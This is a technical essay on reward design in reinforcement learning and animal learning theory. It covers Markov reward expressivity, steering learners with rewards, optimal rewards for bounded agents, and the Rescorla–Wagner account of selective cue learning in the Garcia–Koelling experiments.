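A learner that isn't ideal may play at random anyway. The two rats that pressed levers followed an exponential choice rule, which gives actions equal odds when their values are equal. The rule can also produce other odds. If each choice ends the trial, rewarding each action with the natural logarithm of its intended probability will eventually produce exactly those probabilities. So whether a reward can produce a behaviour also depends on the learner's choice rule.

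### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to say what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, the paper proves that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Some of these tasks still can't be expressed when the discount is chosen along with the reward.

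In one of their examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They score policies by total reward from the starting state, so the two get the same score whatever the reward function. This matters little for rewriting biases or developmental timing as rewards, because the difference never shows in behaviour unless the environment changes.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm for sets of policies compares each acceptable policy with policies that differ from it in one action. It lists the inequalities the reward must satisfy, then either solves them or shows that they have no solution. They applied it to random sets of policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Nearly every condition included some sets that no reward could express, and the share that rewards could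 express fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

Rankings of policies matter because real learners often don't reach the best one. Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can combine several goals into one ranking only as a weighted sum. It can't rank policies by whichever goal they serve worst, for example. If an animal's welfare depends only on whichever it has had less of, food or water, then whether it should eat or drink next depends on how much of each it has had.

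### What history can repair

An animal's hunger and thirst reflect some of its past. Because they are part of its state, a Markov reward can depend on them, which may solve the problem of food and water. If the state doesn't include the relevant information about the past, the reward can depend on the animal's history instead.

Skalse and Abate give an example of risk aversion: preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They proved that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all possible trajectories the same way can differ in their totals only by a constant and a positive multiplier. So no Markov reward can make an animal act on the square root of its total food, for example.

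A history-dependent reward can make an animal choose a sure meal when it has eaten little and gamble when it has eaten a lot. Ignoring discounting, the reward for each meal could be the increase in the square root of the total the animal has eaten. An animal that has eaten nothing then gets 2.24 from a sure meal of 5 and an average of 1.66 from the gamble, so it chooses the sure meal. An animal that has already eaten 100 gets 0.25 from the sure meal and an average of 0.27 from the gamble, so it gambles.

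"Always go in the same direction" needs even less memory. The reward function only has to store the first direction the animal took and subtract a point whenever it takes another. Always going left and always going right then both score 0, and any mixture loses points. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general device for such cases, the *reward machine*, which keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. In its mining example, the machine later gives a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Standard learning methods then work if the learner can observe the machine's memory, but, as with age, giving the learner this extra information changes the learner.

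For random play, the result depends on what the learner remembers. Suppose each move earns 1 if it differs from the previous move and 0 if it repeats it. A learner that can't remember its last move can only choose fixed odds. Equal odds earn an average of 0.67 per move, an even split between rock and paper earns 0.5, and always playing rock earns 0. Equal odds are now the only best policy. A learner that remembers its last move can do better by cycling through rock, paper and scissors, which earns 1 every time and involves no chance at all. In general, if the learner can see everything the reward depends on, at least one of its best policies is free of randomness. (These reward schemes, for risk, direction and random play, are our own constructions.)

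Tasks about what is possible are harder to express as rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, a Markov reward can express this task by penalising every place with no way back. Those places differ between environments, so no single Markov reward works in every environment. Abel and colleagues likewise found tasks that rewards can express in each of several environments, but that no single reward can express in all of them. An inherited wariness of dead ends could have the same problem, since the genome can't contain a map of the animal's burrow.

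Skalse and Abate sketch a solution but do not test it. The agent keeps a second table of values, which estimates how well the agent could get back to the start from each state. The reward depends on these estimates, so it is a learner-reading reward. The reward becomes accurate only as the agent explores, and if the original learner had no second table, the solution adds one.

### Steering a learner while it learns

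Real learners start with some policy and improve it step by step. *Policy teaching* is the study of how someone who controls the rewards can lead such a learner to a chosen policy.

In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest change to an existing reward function that would make a near-optimal planner behave acceptably. Earlier researchers had found efficient methods for forcing one particular policy, but this team allowed any policy that avoided certain forbidden actions. The number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. They proved that even getting close to the smallest change is NP-hard in this setting, so probably no efficient method works in every case, and a suitable reward can exist but be hard to find.

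In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) studied learners whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the reward. One common kind multiplies each action's probability by e^(αA), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here α is the learning rate and A is the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the learner's average action. They proved that large enough rewards, over enough updates, can bring this kind of learner arbitrarily close to a target policy from any starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

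The proof chooses rewards that make each action's advantage proportional to log(target probability / current probability). Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, the target is 0.50 for each, and α is 0.5. If the advantages equal these logarithms up to a constant, which the rescaling removes, the first action's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, then to 0.63 and 0.57. As the learner approaches the target, the difference in reward between the actions shrinks towards zero. The reward has to change with the learner's policy, so it is a learner-reading reward.

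They also tried steering in a game where two players each choose to hunt a stag or gather food. Hunting together gives each player 5 points and gathering together gives each 2. If only one hunts, the hunter gets nothing and the gatherer gets 4. Learners often settled on gathering, but steering rewards led them to hunt together. In a grid-world version, the players were neural networks with thousands of weights, and the steering method had access only to their recent behaviour. Steering still worked, so a record of behaviour may be enough where reading the weights is impractical.

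Such rewards have to suit the learner. Huang and colleagues trained one steering strategy for learners with an average learning rate of 1.0 and another for learners with an average of 0.7. On the slower learners, the strategy trained for them succeeded 99 per cent of the time, while the other succeeded 13 per cent of the time. A third strategy, which estimated the learning rate as it went, succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

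*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) extends steering to large populations. It assumes only that each agent, over any long stretch of time, does nearly as well on average as the best fixed policy would have done. With a single state, one of its rewards gives each action its target share minus its current share, plus a constant that keeps the reward from being negative. Suppose the population plays rock 50 per cent of the time, paper 30 and scissors 20, and the target is a third each. Before the constant is added, the rewards are −0.17 for rock, 0.03 for paper and 0.13 for scissors. Rarer moves receive higher rewards until the shares are equal.

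Another of their rewards works with many states, even if the designer doesn't know how actions change them. The population's behaviour, averaged over time, approaches the target. If the agents have no other rewards, the average reward the designer gives them shrinks to zero. If their own rewards favour different behaviour, the designer has to keep giving rewards.

A reward that depends on current behaviour can therefore produce equal-odds play. But this reward depends on the population's average behaviour, so a group in which a third of the agents always play rock, a third paper and a third scissors would also satisfy it.

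*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a method that steers a single learner by raising the reward, in each round, for actions that a target policy rates above the learner's current average. The thesis proves that, for a learner that looks only at the next reward, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. It also warns that changing the rewards could make learning unstable.

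### The triviality objection

All these steering rewards contain the target policy, which the designer needs to calculate the logarithms, the missing shares or the ratings. The reward of 0 and −1 is the plainest case, since it is a list of the right action in every state. Saying that a chick pecks at spots because it has a reward for doing whatever chicks do doesn't explain the pecking, since this only moves the specification of the behaviour into the reward.

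A more general method seems to turn every bias into a reward, though this is our own deduction, not a published result. Given a learner A, an altered learner A′ and the original reward R, we can build a reward function that contains a complete simulation of A′. It feeds the simulation everything A experiences, along with the rewards R would have given, and computes what A′ would do next. It then gives A a reward of 0 for doing the same and −1 for doing anything else. An ideal A that could see what the simulation was about to do would copy A′ at every stage and in every environment. The reward function needs only the history and any random starting values that the history doesn't reveal.

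The trick is weaker for a real learner. Suppose a real rat with a learning rate of 0.2 has two levers and always presses the one with the higher value. The simulated rat has pressed lever A for a long time. The real rat's value for A is 0. It has tried B ten times, losing a point each time, so its value for B is −0.89. If the simulated rat now switches to B, the real rat makes eleven wrong presses before A's value falls below B's.

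A reward function that also reads the learner's values can do better. To move an entry Q(s, a) to any number v in a single update, it pays

r = Q(s, a) + (v − Q(s, a))/α − γ max Q(s′, ·)

In this example each press ends the trial, so the last term is zero. If the rat gets −5 for pressing A, its value for A drops from 0 to −1 and it presses B next, so a single penalty replaces eleven mistakes. But all the learning here happens in the reward function, and the rat's table only stores the results.

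Even this reward can't affect anything the animal does before its first update. With Q-learning, each reward changes only the table entry for the action just taken in the state just left. If A′ can learn in one place that a certain kind of place is dangerous, its behaviour may change in many other places at once, but A's entries for those places stay the same until it has acted there. Rewards also can't produce behaviour that the learner has no way to represent.

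### Counting the bits

The triviality objection would succeed if any reward function, however long, counted as an explanation. We can make the objection precise by counting the bits of information each description needs. One *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

If evolution changes an animal's learning rate and we recast the change as a list of the actions the animal ends up taking, the description may be 200 times as long as one that gives the learning rate itself. Specifying one of 1,024 possible learning rates takes ten bits. Specifying one of four actions takes two bits, so an arbitrary table of the right action in each of 1,000 states takes 2,000 bits.

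A table with a pattern needs fewer bits. "Always turn left" is short however many states there are. But if the pattern comes from a changed learning rate, the shortest description of the table may be a simulation of the altered learner, which is the simulating reward again. That reward can't be shorter than the bias either, apart from small differences due to the choice of language. Even if the same genes built both the learner and its simulated copy, the genome would still have to specify the ten bits in which they differ and the machinery for comparing them. The animal would also need brain tissue for a second learner.

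Some recasts have short descriptions. The falling reward that made a slow rat match a quick one has two adjustable numbers, the size of the first bonus and how fast it fades, so describing it takes about 20 bits plus the formula. The learner-reading reward 2x − Q has only one adjustable number, but it needs a connection that carries the rat's current value estimate, Q, to its reward system.

In other cases the reward is a shorter description than the policy. One test environment in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* is a 7-by-7 grid divided into four rooms, where the agent gets a reward for only one action in one cell. With 49 cells and four actions there are 196 possibilities, so eight bits are enough to specify the rewarded one. An arbitrary policy takes 98 bits. The agent gets the rest of the information from experience, by finding out where the walls are.

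| What the genome would specify, with 1,000 states and four actions | Bits |
|---|---|
| One of 1,024 learning rates | 10 |
| The one action in the one state that earns a reward | 12 |
| The right action in every state | 2,000 |

More precise rewards also take more bits to specify. Abel and colleagues' efficient algorithm works only if rewards can take infinitely many values, and they proved that a version of the problem with a finite set of reward values is NP-hard. A genome can specify numbers only to limited precision, so the problem evolution faces may be closer to the NP-hard version.

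The Human Genome Project found about 3 billion letters in human DNA. Each is one of four, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, and some of those must specify the rest of the body. A table listing one of four actions for each of 1,000 states takes 2,000 bits, so 3 million such tables would fit in the genome. But an animal faces far more than 1,000 states. If just 32 yes-or-no facts describe its situation, there are about 4.3 billion possible states, and listing an action for each would take 8.6 billion bits, more than the genome can hold. Specifying a reward for one action in one of those states would take 34 bits, 32 for the state and 2 for the action.

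## Can a better reward make up for a more limited architecture?

An ideal learner can work out a long list of right actions from a short reward. A real animal may die before it finishes, plan only a few steps ahead, or fail to sense what it needs to know. Evolution can improve the learner, for example with a larger memory, or change the reward instead.

### The optimal reward problem

Engineers usually use one reward function for two purposes: judging an agent and training it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separated the two. The designer has a fixed measure of success, F, but can train the agent on any reward function R from a set of candidates. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the candidate that makes a given agent A score highest on F:

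R* = arg max E[F(h)], over all candidates R

Here h is everything that happens in agent A's life as it learns from R, and E is the average over chance events. Singh and colleagues posed the same problem for evolution, with fitness as the measure. If the designer's own measure is one of the candidate rewards, the best reward can't score lower than that measure would if used as the reward.

The best reward may even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, simulated a Q-learning animal that could eat worms for 0.04 points each, or carry them to a pond as bait and eat fish for 1 point each. Fishing took much longer to learn, because the animal had to carry each worm a long way without eating it. Sorg varied the animal's lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifespans between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very pleasant and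 fish very unpleasant. The animal could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have died before catching enough fish to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward made fish pleasant and worms unpleasant. When the animal learned from the original points, fishing was worthwhile only for lifespans of about 40,000 steps or more.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) instead want a reward function that ranks courses of events in the same order as the designer does. Such a reward keeps the agent's goals in line with the designer's, but Sorg's fish example shows that it can lower the score of an agent with too little time to learn.

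A short life can also make play worth rewarding. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of its life. The best reward function gave the hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 when a box opened. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it had already learned how to reach them when the food appeared.

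### Six types of agent

To find out what a new reward contributes, Sorg and colleagues define six types of agent. An agent's settings are everything about it except its reward, including its learning rate and how far ahead it plans. The designer can leave the settings as they are, choose the best ones the available computing power allows, or imagine having no limits. In each case, the agent can learn from either the designer's measure or the best reward.

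| | Settings left as they are | Best affordable settings | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's measure | A | B | C |
| Learns from the best reward | D | E | F |

Each comparison isolates a different effect:

- *A and D* have the same settings, so any difference between them comes from the reward alone. A recast has to work in the same way, by changing only the reward.
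- *A and B* learn from the same reward, so the difference is what better settings achieve.
- *B and C* show how much the designer loses through limited computing power.
- *B and E* show whether a new reward still helps after the designer has improved the settings as far as possible.
- *C and F* score the same, as Sorg explains, because an agent without limits already does as well as possible by the designer's measure.

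Sorg and colleagues expect E to do better than B in many environments. But finding the best settings within the learner's limits is usually too much work, so their experiments compare A with D. The experiments show how much a reward can help a given learner, but not whether better settings would have helped as much.

### Planning too few steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues' first experiment used the simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors, but this time the bird could see the worm from anywhere and was limited in how far ahead it could plan. A bird with a planning depth of 3 considers every sequence of three actions, uses its model of the world to predict the reward for each, and chooses the best. If the worm is six steps away, it predicts no reward from any sequence and moves at random. From the most distant starting point, the bird needs a depth of 8 to predict eating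 the worm.

The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus is 0 if the bird took the action there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination separately at each depth from 0 to 9.

At depth 0, the bird didn't consider rewards when it chose, so every reward function produced random movement. At depth 8 or more, no other reward did better than the reward for eating. At the depths in between, the bonus sent the bird systematically through the corridors until a worm came within its planning range. In some cases this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

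*Acrobot*, a standard test in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line, gave a similar result. The agent was limited in how finely it could distinguish the arm's positions and speeds. An extra reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent divided each position and speed into only two ranges and its value estimates were too crude to use the height. At many resolutions, improving the reward helped more than changing the resolution would have.

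A learner may need almost no foresight if its reward already accounts for the long-term consequences of its actions. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of a learner that looks only at the next reward, with a designer who already knows how good each action is in the long run. If there are four actions and the learner is at first equally likely to choose each, then in the slowest case the first reward function rules out only the worst action, the next rules out the second worst as well, and after three rounds only the best is left.

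### A poor view of the food

In the second experiment, Sorg and colleagues returned to the bird that could see a worm only from the same square but had no limit on how far ahead it could plan. They ran it for 200,000 steps and compared it with a bird that kept track of where the worm might still be.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
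| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Keeps track of possible worm locations | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

With the original reward, the bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where the bird had found food before. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to the bonus as to eating. With that reward, the bird's model was still wrong, but the bird ate about 65 per cent as much as the one that tracked the worm.

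The bird must keep exploring for its whole life because each new worm appears somewhere else. Potential-based shaping can't produce this lasting change because it doesn't alter the best policy.

### Counting the cost of the search

These results leave out the computing needed to find the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward function makes the agent score higher on the designer's measure than the original reward does, however much computing it takes to find. *Strong mitigation* means that an agent does better by using part of a fixed amount of computing to find a good reward than by using all of it to plan with the original one.

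They built agents with two parts. One part plans and acts, and the other keeps adjusting the reward function according to how well the agent does by the designer's measure. They tested planning depths from 3 to 11 in a small foraging world. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision, a shallow planner that also searched for a reward did better than a deeper planner with the original reward. With more time, planning deeper worked better than searching for a reward, and at depth 11 the original reward produced the best possible behaviour.

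The board game Othello was a larger test. The reward-searching agents learned how much each square was worth while they played against a fixed opponent. Learning these values nearly doubled the time per move for the deepest planners. Even so, given equal time per move, the reward-searching agents won more often than the other agents.

In a simulated taxi town, one version of the method learned to choose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting the driver a series of subgoals. It did well when the driver already had an accurate model of the town but poorly when the driver was still learning one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the driver's changing behaviour may have misled the part that chose the rewards.

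For an animal, much of the search for a reward function happens before birth, through natural selection over many generations, and the animal inherits the result. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can be worthwhile when the agent uses the reward for long enough that the benefit outweighs the effort of the search. Weak mitigation is therefore enough to show that an inherited reward could make up for a limit, though the amount of search required still affects whether evolution would produce that reward before it produced a better learner.

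### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Zheng and colleagues imitated this division between generations and lifetimes. Their reward function was a neural network with a memory of everything in the agent's life, and only this network passed from one lifetime to the next. Each agent began with random behaviour and learned from the network's rewards by an ordinary method. The researchers calculated how a small change in the network would have altered the agent's learning, then adjusted the network to increase the task reward over the agent's whole life.

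Agents learned how to explore from the trained rewards. In one world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a life of 200 episodes. The reward network rewarded it for visiting new places until it found the goal, and afterwards for returning there. A standard novelty bonus kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal. In another world, object A could be good or bad, B was always bad and C was always good, but their exact values differed from life to life. The network's rewards led the agent to try A and C once each, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C was better. The agent had no memory of earlier episodes, so it relied on the reward network's memory.

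The rewards also prepared agents for regular changes. In a third world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalise the agent for going to its current favourite. This made the agent's choices more random, and it adapted faster after the swap than agents that learned from the task reward.

Zheng and colleagues describe an inherited reward as specifying *what* to do and an inherited policy as specifying *how* to do it. Agents that inherited a reward started more slowly than those that inherited a policy, but ended up about as good as those with the better of the two inherited policies. The reward had the advantage when the learner changed. It still worked for agents that could also move diagonally, as it had for those with swapped controls. It also worked for Q-learners, although the researchers had trained it on learners that adjust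 their action probabilities directly.

Recent results on how well such rewards carry over are more mixed. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* trained 1,560 agents for about 2 million steps each, or some 3.1 billion in total, to choose the twelve numbers that define each reward function. This is a case of weak mitigation because the search required so much computation. The study then tested the chosen reward on a task not used in the search, in which an agent had to find a key behind one of several doors and unlock another door. The table gives the agents' average success rate over all of training.

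| Reward | Success rate on the new task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.4% |
| Task reward and a bonus for novelty | 6% |
| Task reward and the reward found by search | 46% |
| Task reward and a reward designed by hand | 77% |

Only 4 of the 20 agents with the searched reward had fully mastered the task by the end, compared with all 20 with the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an advantage here. It also rewarded exploring, but the key was the only object it rewarded agents for picking up, and the locked door was the only door it rewarded them for opening. On a task where it rewarded picking up any object and opening or closing any door, it did worse than the searched reward. The searched reward may have done poorly on the locked-door task because it rewarded only the first door in each episode, so an agent could have used up that reward before reaching the locked door.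 The study did not test this explanation.

### What no reward can add

A reward can lead a learner only to behaviour that the learner is able to carry out. If Π(A) is the set of policies that learner A can carry out, then

best score of A under any reward ≤ best score of any policy in Π(A) ≤ best score of any policy at all

A better reward can close the first gap, which arises when the learner fails to find the best policy available to it, but not the second, which depends on which policies are available. In the extreme case, the bird with a planning depth of 0 can only move at random, so no reward can change its behavior.

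Here is an example of our own. A rat sees a light on its left or its right, walks down a corridor and reaches a junction. The food is on the side where the light was, and the side is random on each trial. The rat is a Q-learner with no memory, so the junction looks the same to it after either light. If it turns left with probability p, its chance of finding the food is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The p cancels out, so the rat finds the food half the time whatever it has learned. Making the pellet worth a thousand points wouldn't help, and neither would a reward that depends on the rat's history or values. Q-learning changes the values for the junction only when the rat leaves the junction, so no reward that arrives between the light and the junction can affect which way the rat turns.

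A reward can sometimes work around the problem. If the rat can feel which wall it is walking beside, a reward for keeping to the side where the light was would make the two arrivals at the junction feel different. The rat could then learn to turn correctly after each. The reward merely helps the rat find this policy, which was already in the set because it uses only differences the rat can sense.

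Sorg and colleagues' Dark Room experiment shows another way a reward can compensate for a limitation, by leading the bird to avoid places where the limitation matters. The bird couldn't tell apart the two squares of a room in the middle of its world. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its model made errors, so it took the longer route around the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the maximum for a bird that avoids the room. But the reward didn't enable the bird to use the shortest route, which led through the room.

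The bird that couldn't see the worm from a distance seems to break the limit, since it acted differently on different visits to the same square. It could do this because it looked up its reward function before every move, and the bonus depended on what it had done recently. A rat that planned this way could also solve the junction if its reward function recorded which side the light was on and gave a larger reward for turning to that side. Two situations are therefore identical to a learner only if any rewards it can look up before acting are also identical.

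Sorg proved that a suitable reward can make a planner of this kind follow any policy, even if it plans only one step ahead. The proof covers policies that depend on the current state, and Sorg writes that it could easily be extended to policies that depend on the whole history. Sorg also points out that all the computation can therefore move from the agent into the reward function, where it still has to be counted. The triviality objection applies here too, because a reward function that handles memory, planning and choice is itself the learner.

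The natural remedy for the rat is one extra bit of memory that records which light came on. The rat then has two separate sets of values for the junction, and an ordinary reward of 1 per pellet is enough for it to learn to turn the right way every time. A sense that detects the food from the junction would also work. Similarly, the bird that kept track of the worm ate more than the forgetful bird did under any reward. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes more broadly that more capable artificial systems may need memory, communication and learning at several speeds, as well as a mixture of internal rewards, but this proposal has not yet been tested.

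But memory and new senses change the learner, because they add to the set of policies it can follow. If a mutation gives the rat its extra bit of memory, no reward can reproduce the effect in a Q-learning rat that lacks that bit, unless that rat can find a way to make the two arrivals at the junction look or feel different.

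## Can a reward decide which cues an animal learns about?

Animals also learn unequally about cues they can sense well. The rats that avoided a flavour but not a light after falling ill could see the light, since other rats soon avoid it if a shock follows. One explanation is associability, meaning that evolution could give tastes, sounds and sights different learning rates.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

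Much of the theory of cue learning goes back to a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It describes what happens when a cue, such as a tone, comes before an outcome, such as food or a shock. Each cue has an *associative strength* V, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the cue appears. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give the change in cue A's strength on one trial, which in the notation used here is

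ΔV(A) = α(A) β (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the highest strength the outcome can support, which is larger for a stronger shock. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The bracketed term is therefore a prediction error shared by every cue on the trial. The learning rate α(A) depends on the cue, and a second rate, β, depends on the outcome. The examples below set β to 1.

Reward affects learning through λ, while α is a property of the learner. As with the lever-pressing rats, a larger reward raises the final strength of a cue that appears alone, but a higher learning rate only makes the cue reach that strength sooner.

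Earlier theories gave each cue its own error. Sharing the error explains *blocking*, which Leon Kamin reported in 1969. He gave rats a shock after one cue until they expected it, then added a second cue and kept the shock the same. The rats learned very little about the second cue. The first cue already predicted the shock, so the shared error was close to zero and the second cue's strength hardly changed.

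### One cue on its own

Suppose an animal's learning rate for a cue is 0.1, and evolution could have made it 0.4. A reward function that reads the cue's current strength can make the slow animal learn at the faster rate. It replaces the outcome λ with

λ′ = V + 4(λ − V)

The animal's error is then 4(λ − V), and its rate of 0.1 turns that into a change of 0.4(λ − V).

On the first trial, λ is 1 and V is 0. The fast animal's strength rises by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The slow animal receives 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and its strength rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. On the second trial, V is 0.4 for both. The fast animal's strength rises by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The slow animal receives 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.8, so its error is 2.4 and its strength also rises by 0.24. Both strengths are now 0.64.

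Replacing the 4 with the ratio of any two learning rates gives the general recast. The reward of 2x − Q that let a slow rat copy a quick one has a ratio of 2. With a ratio of 0, every outcome matches what the animal expected, so it learns nothing. The recast also works for a table of values, because Q-learning corrects one entry at a time and the reward function can use a different ratio for each. But the recast can't raise a learning rate of zero, as when development closes a pathway for a time, because any error multiplied by zero gives no change.

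### Two cues that always appear together

Now let two cues, A and B, always appear together, with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and strengths that start at zero. On each trial, each strength changes by the cue's own rate times the same error δ. After n trials,

V(A) = α(A) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

V(B) = α(B) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

The two sums are identical, so V(A) is always four times V(B). We deduced this from the rule ourselves, and the proof holds for any errors. Because rewards affect only the errors, the proof covers rewards that change with age or depend on the animal's whole history or its associative strengths.

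The table compares this animal with one that has the opposite bias, a rate of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. The outcome is always 1.

| Trial | Error, both animals | Original: A | Original: B | Altered: A | Altered: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.70 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

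No sequence of rewards takes the original animal to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A reward of 4 would raise B to 0.8, but it would also raise A to 3.2.

Both animals expect the same outcome from the pair of cues on every trial, so they behave the same way throughout learning as long as the cues appear together. If the environment changes and A appears without B, the original animal expects 0.8 and the altered one expects 0.2.

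We can see why on a graph with V(A) on the horizontal axis and V(B) on the vertical. Each trial moves the original animal along a line with a slope of 1/4. A larger reward makes the step longer, and a reward smaller than the animal expects reverses it. But the error is a single number, so it can't change the slope. Changing the cues' learning rates or showing the animal a different set of cues can change it. The recast worked with one cue because there was only one line to move along.

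The result also holds if animals store the whole pattern of cues as one unit, rather than a separate strength for each cue, as John Pearce proposed in 1987. In his model, animals respond to other patterns according to how similar they are to the stored one. Pearce and Bouton explain that this similarity is the square of the number of elements two patterns share, divided by the product of the number in each. Suppose A has four elements and B has one, so the pair has five. A's similarity to the pair is then 4²/(4 × 5) = 0.8, and B's is 1²/(1 × 5) = 0.2. Rewards change the strength of the stored pattern but not these similarities, so an animal trained only on the pair responds four times as strongly to A as to B.

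### When the cues also appear apart

A defender of rewards can reply that cues rarely stay together for a lifetime. Suppose A sometimes appears alone and brings a reward of 0.2, B sometimes appears alone and brings 0.8, and the pair still brings 1. A's strength moves towards 0.2 and B's towards 0.8. Those values add up to the pair's reward of 1, so no trial produces an error and the strengths stay there. The reward is Markov because it depends only on which cues are present.

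A learner-reading reward needs only one trial with each cue to bring the animal to the target. If the original animal has already settled at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, a reward of −0.7 when A appears alone gives an error of −1.5 and lowers A by 0.6, to 0.2. A reward of 6.2 when B appears alone gives an error of 6 and raises B by 0.6, to 0.8.

Whether a reward can replace an innate attention bias depends on the animal's habitat. A genome can specify a reward for encountering a berry's colour without its taste, but that reward has no effect in a habitat where the animal never encounters the two separately.

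Trials that present each cue alone also weaken the bias that the reward is supposed to imitate. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, A's strength stops changing on average when the errors on all trials that include A average zero, and the same is true of B. The learning rates multiply these averages but don't affect where they reach zero. When the cues always appear together, both conditions reduce to V(A) + V(B) = 1, which many pairs of strengths satisfy, and the learning rates determine which pair the animal reaches. When each cue also appears alone, only one pair satisfies both conditions, so animals with different learning rates end up with the same strengths. An innate difference in associability therefore has its most lasting effect when the cues always appear together, which is also when a reward can't reproduce it.

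### Taste, light, illness and shock

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, combined two kinds of cue with two kinds of punishment. Each time thirsty rats licked a spout, they got mildly saccharin-flavored water and set off a light and a noise. One group received electric shocks to the feet, while other rats became ill from X-rays or a toxin. After several trials, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise much more than they avoided sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

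Garcia recalls in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that several journals rejected the paper. The team therefore repeated the experiment with food, using the size and taste of pellets as cues for hungry rats. Shock made the rats avoid pellets by size but not taste, and illness made them avoid pellets by taste but not size.

A single punishment signal with fixed cue learning rates can't produce this crossover. The first experiment presented the cues together, so the strengths of their aversions had to change in proportion to their learning rates. If the rate is 0.4 for taste and 0.1 for light and noise, repeated punishment of size λ = 1 leaves an aversion of strength V = 0.8 to the taste and 0.2 to the light and noise, whether the punishment is illness or shock. Making the shock four times as strong gives 3.2 and 0.8. Giving each punishment its own learning rate β doesn't help, because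 β multiplies the changes in both strengths equally. Exchanging the two cue rates would explain the shocked rats but not the sick ones. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, likewise notes that neither more noticeable tastes nor a stronger punishment predicts a crossover.

The proof depends on both cues being equally fresh in memory when the punishment arrives. Shock is immediate but illness takes time, and a taste might linger after the memory of a light has faded. That difference would also be a property of the learner, but it could produce a crossover without a separate learning rate for each punishment. But Garcia reports that when several researchers varied the timing, intensity and location of shocks to imitate illness, the selectivity did not change.

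A more serious weakness was the lack of control groups. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested in 1976 that the punishments might simply change what rats notice. Domjan and Van Miller found that they do, but only briefly. Shock made rats wary of a new light or noise immediately afterwards but not five minutes later. Illness made them wary of a new taste after 35 minutes but not after six hours.

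To exclude these effects, Miller and Domjan gave six groups of rats a single training trial. Licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then the rat received a shock, an injection that made it ill, or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, each punished rat received the other punishment, so that all had experienced both. On the sixth day, rats almost completely avoided the taste if illness had followed it and the light if shock had followed it. Rats given the other two pairings showed no sign of having learned from them.

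However, each of these rats was exposed to only one of the cues, so a history-dependent reward could still explain the result if it punished illness only after a taste and shock only after a light. That reward would have to contain the list of pairings we wanted to explain, and it would treat illness as harmless to a rat that had seen only a light. It would also fail in Garcia and Koelling's original experiment, where each rat was exposed to both cues before the punishment and a single reward value had to apply to both.

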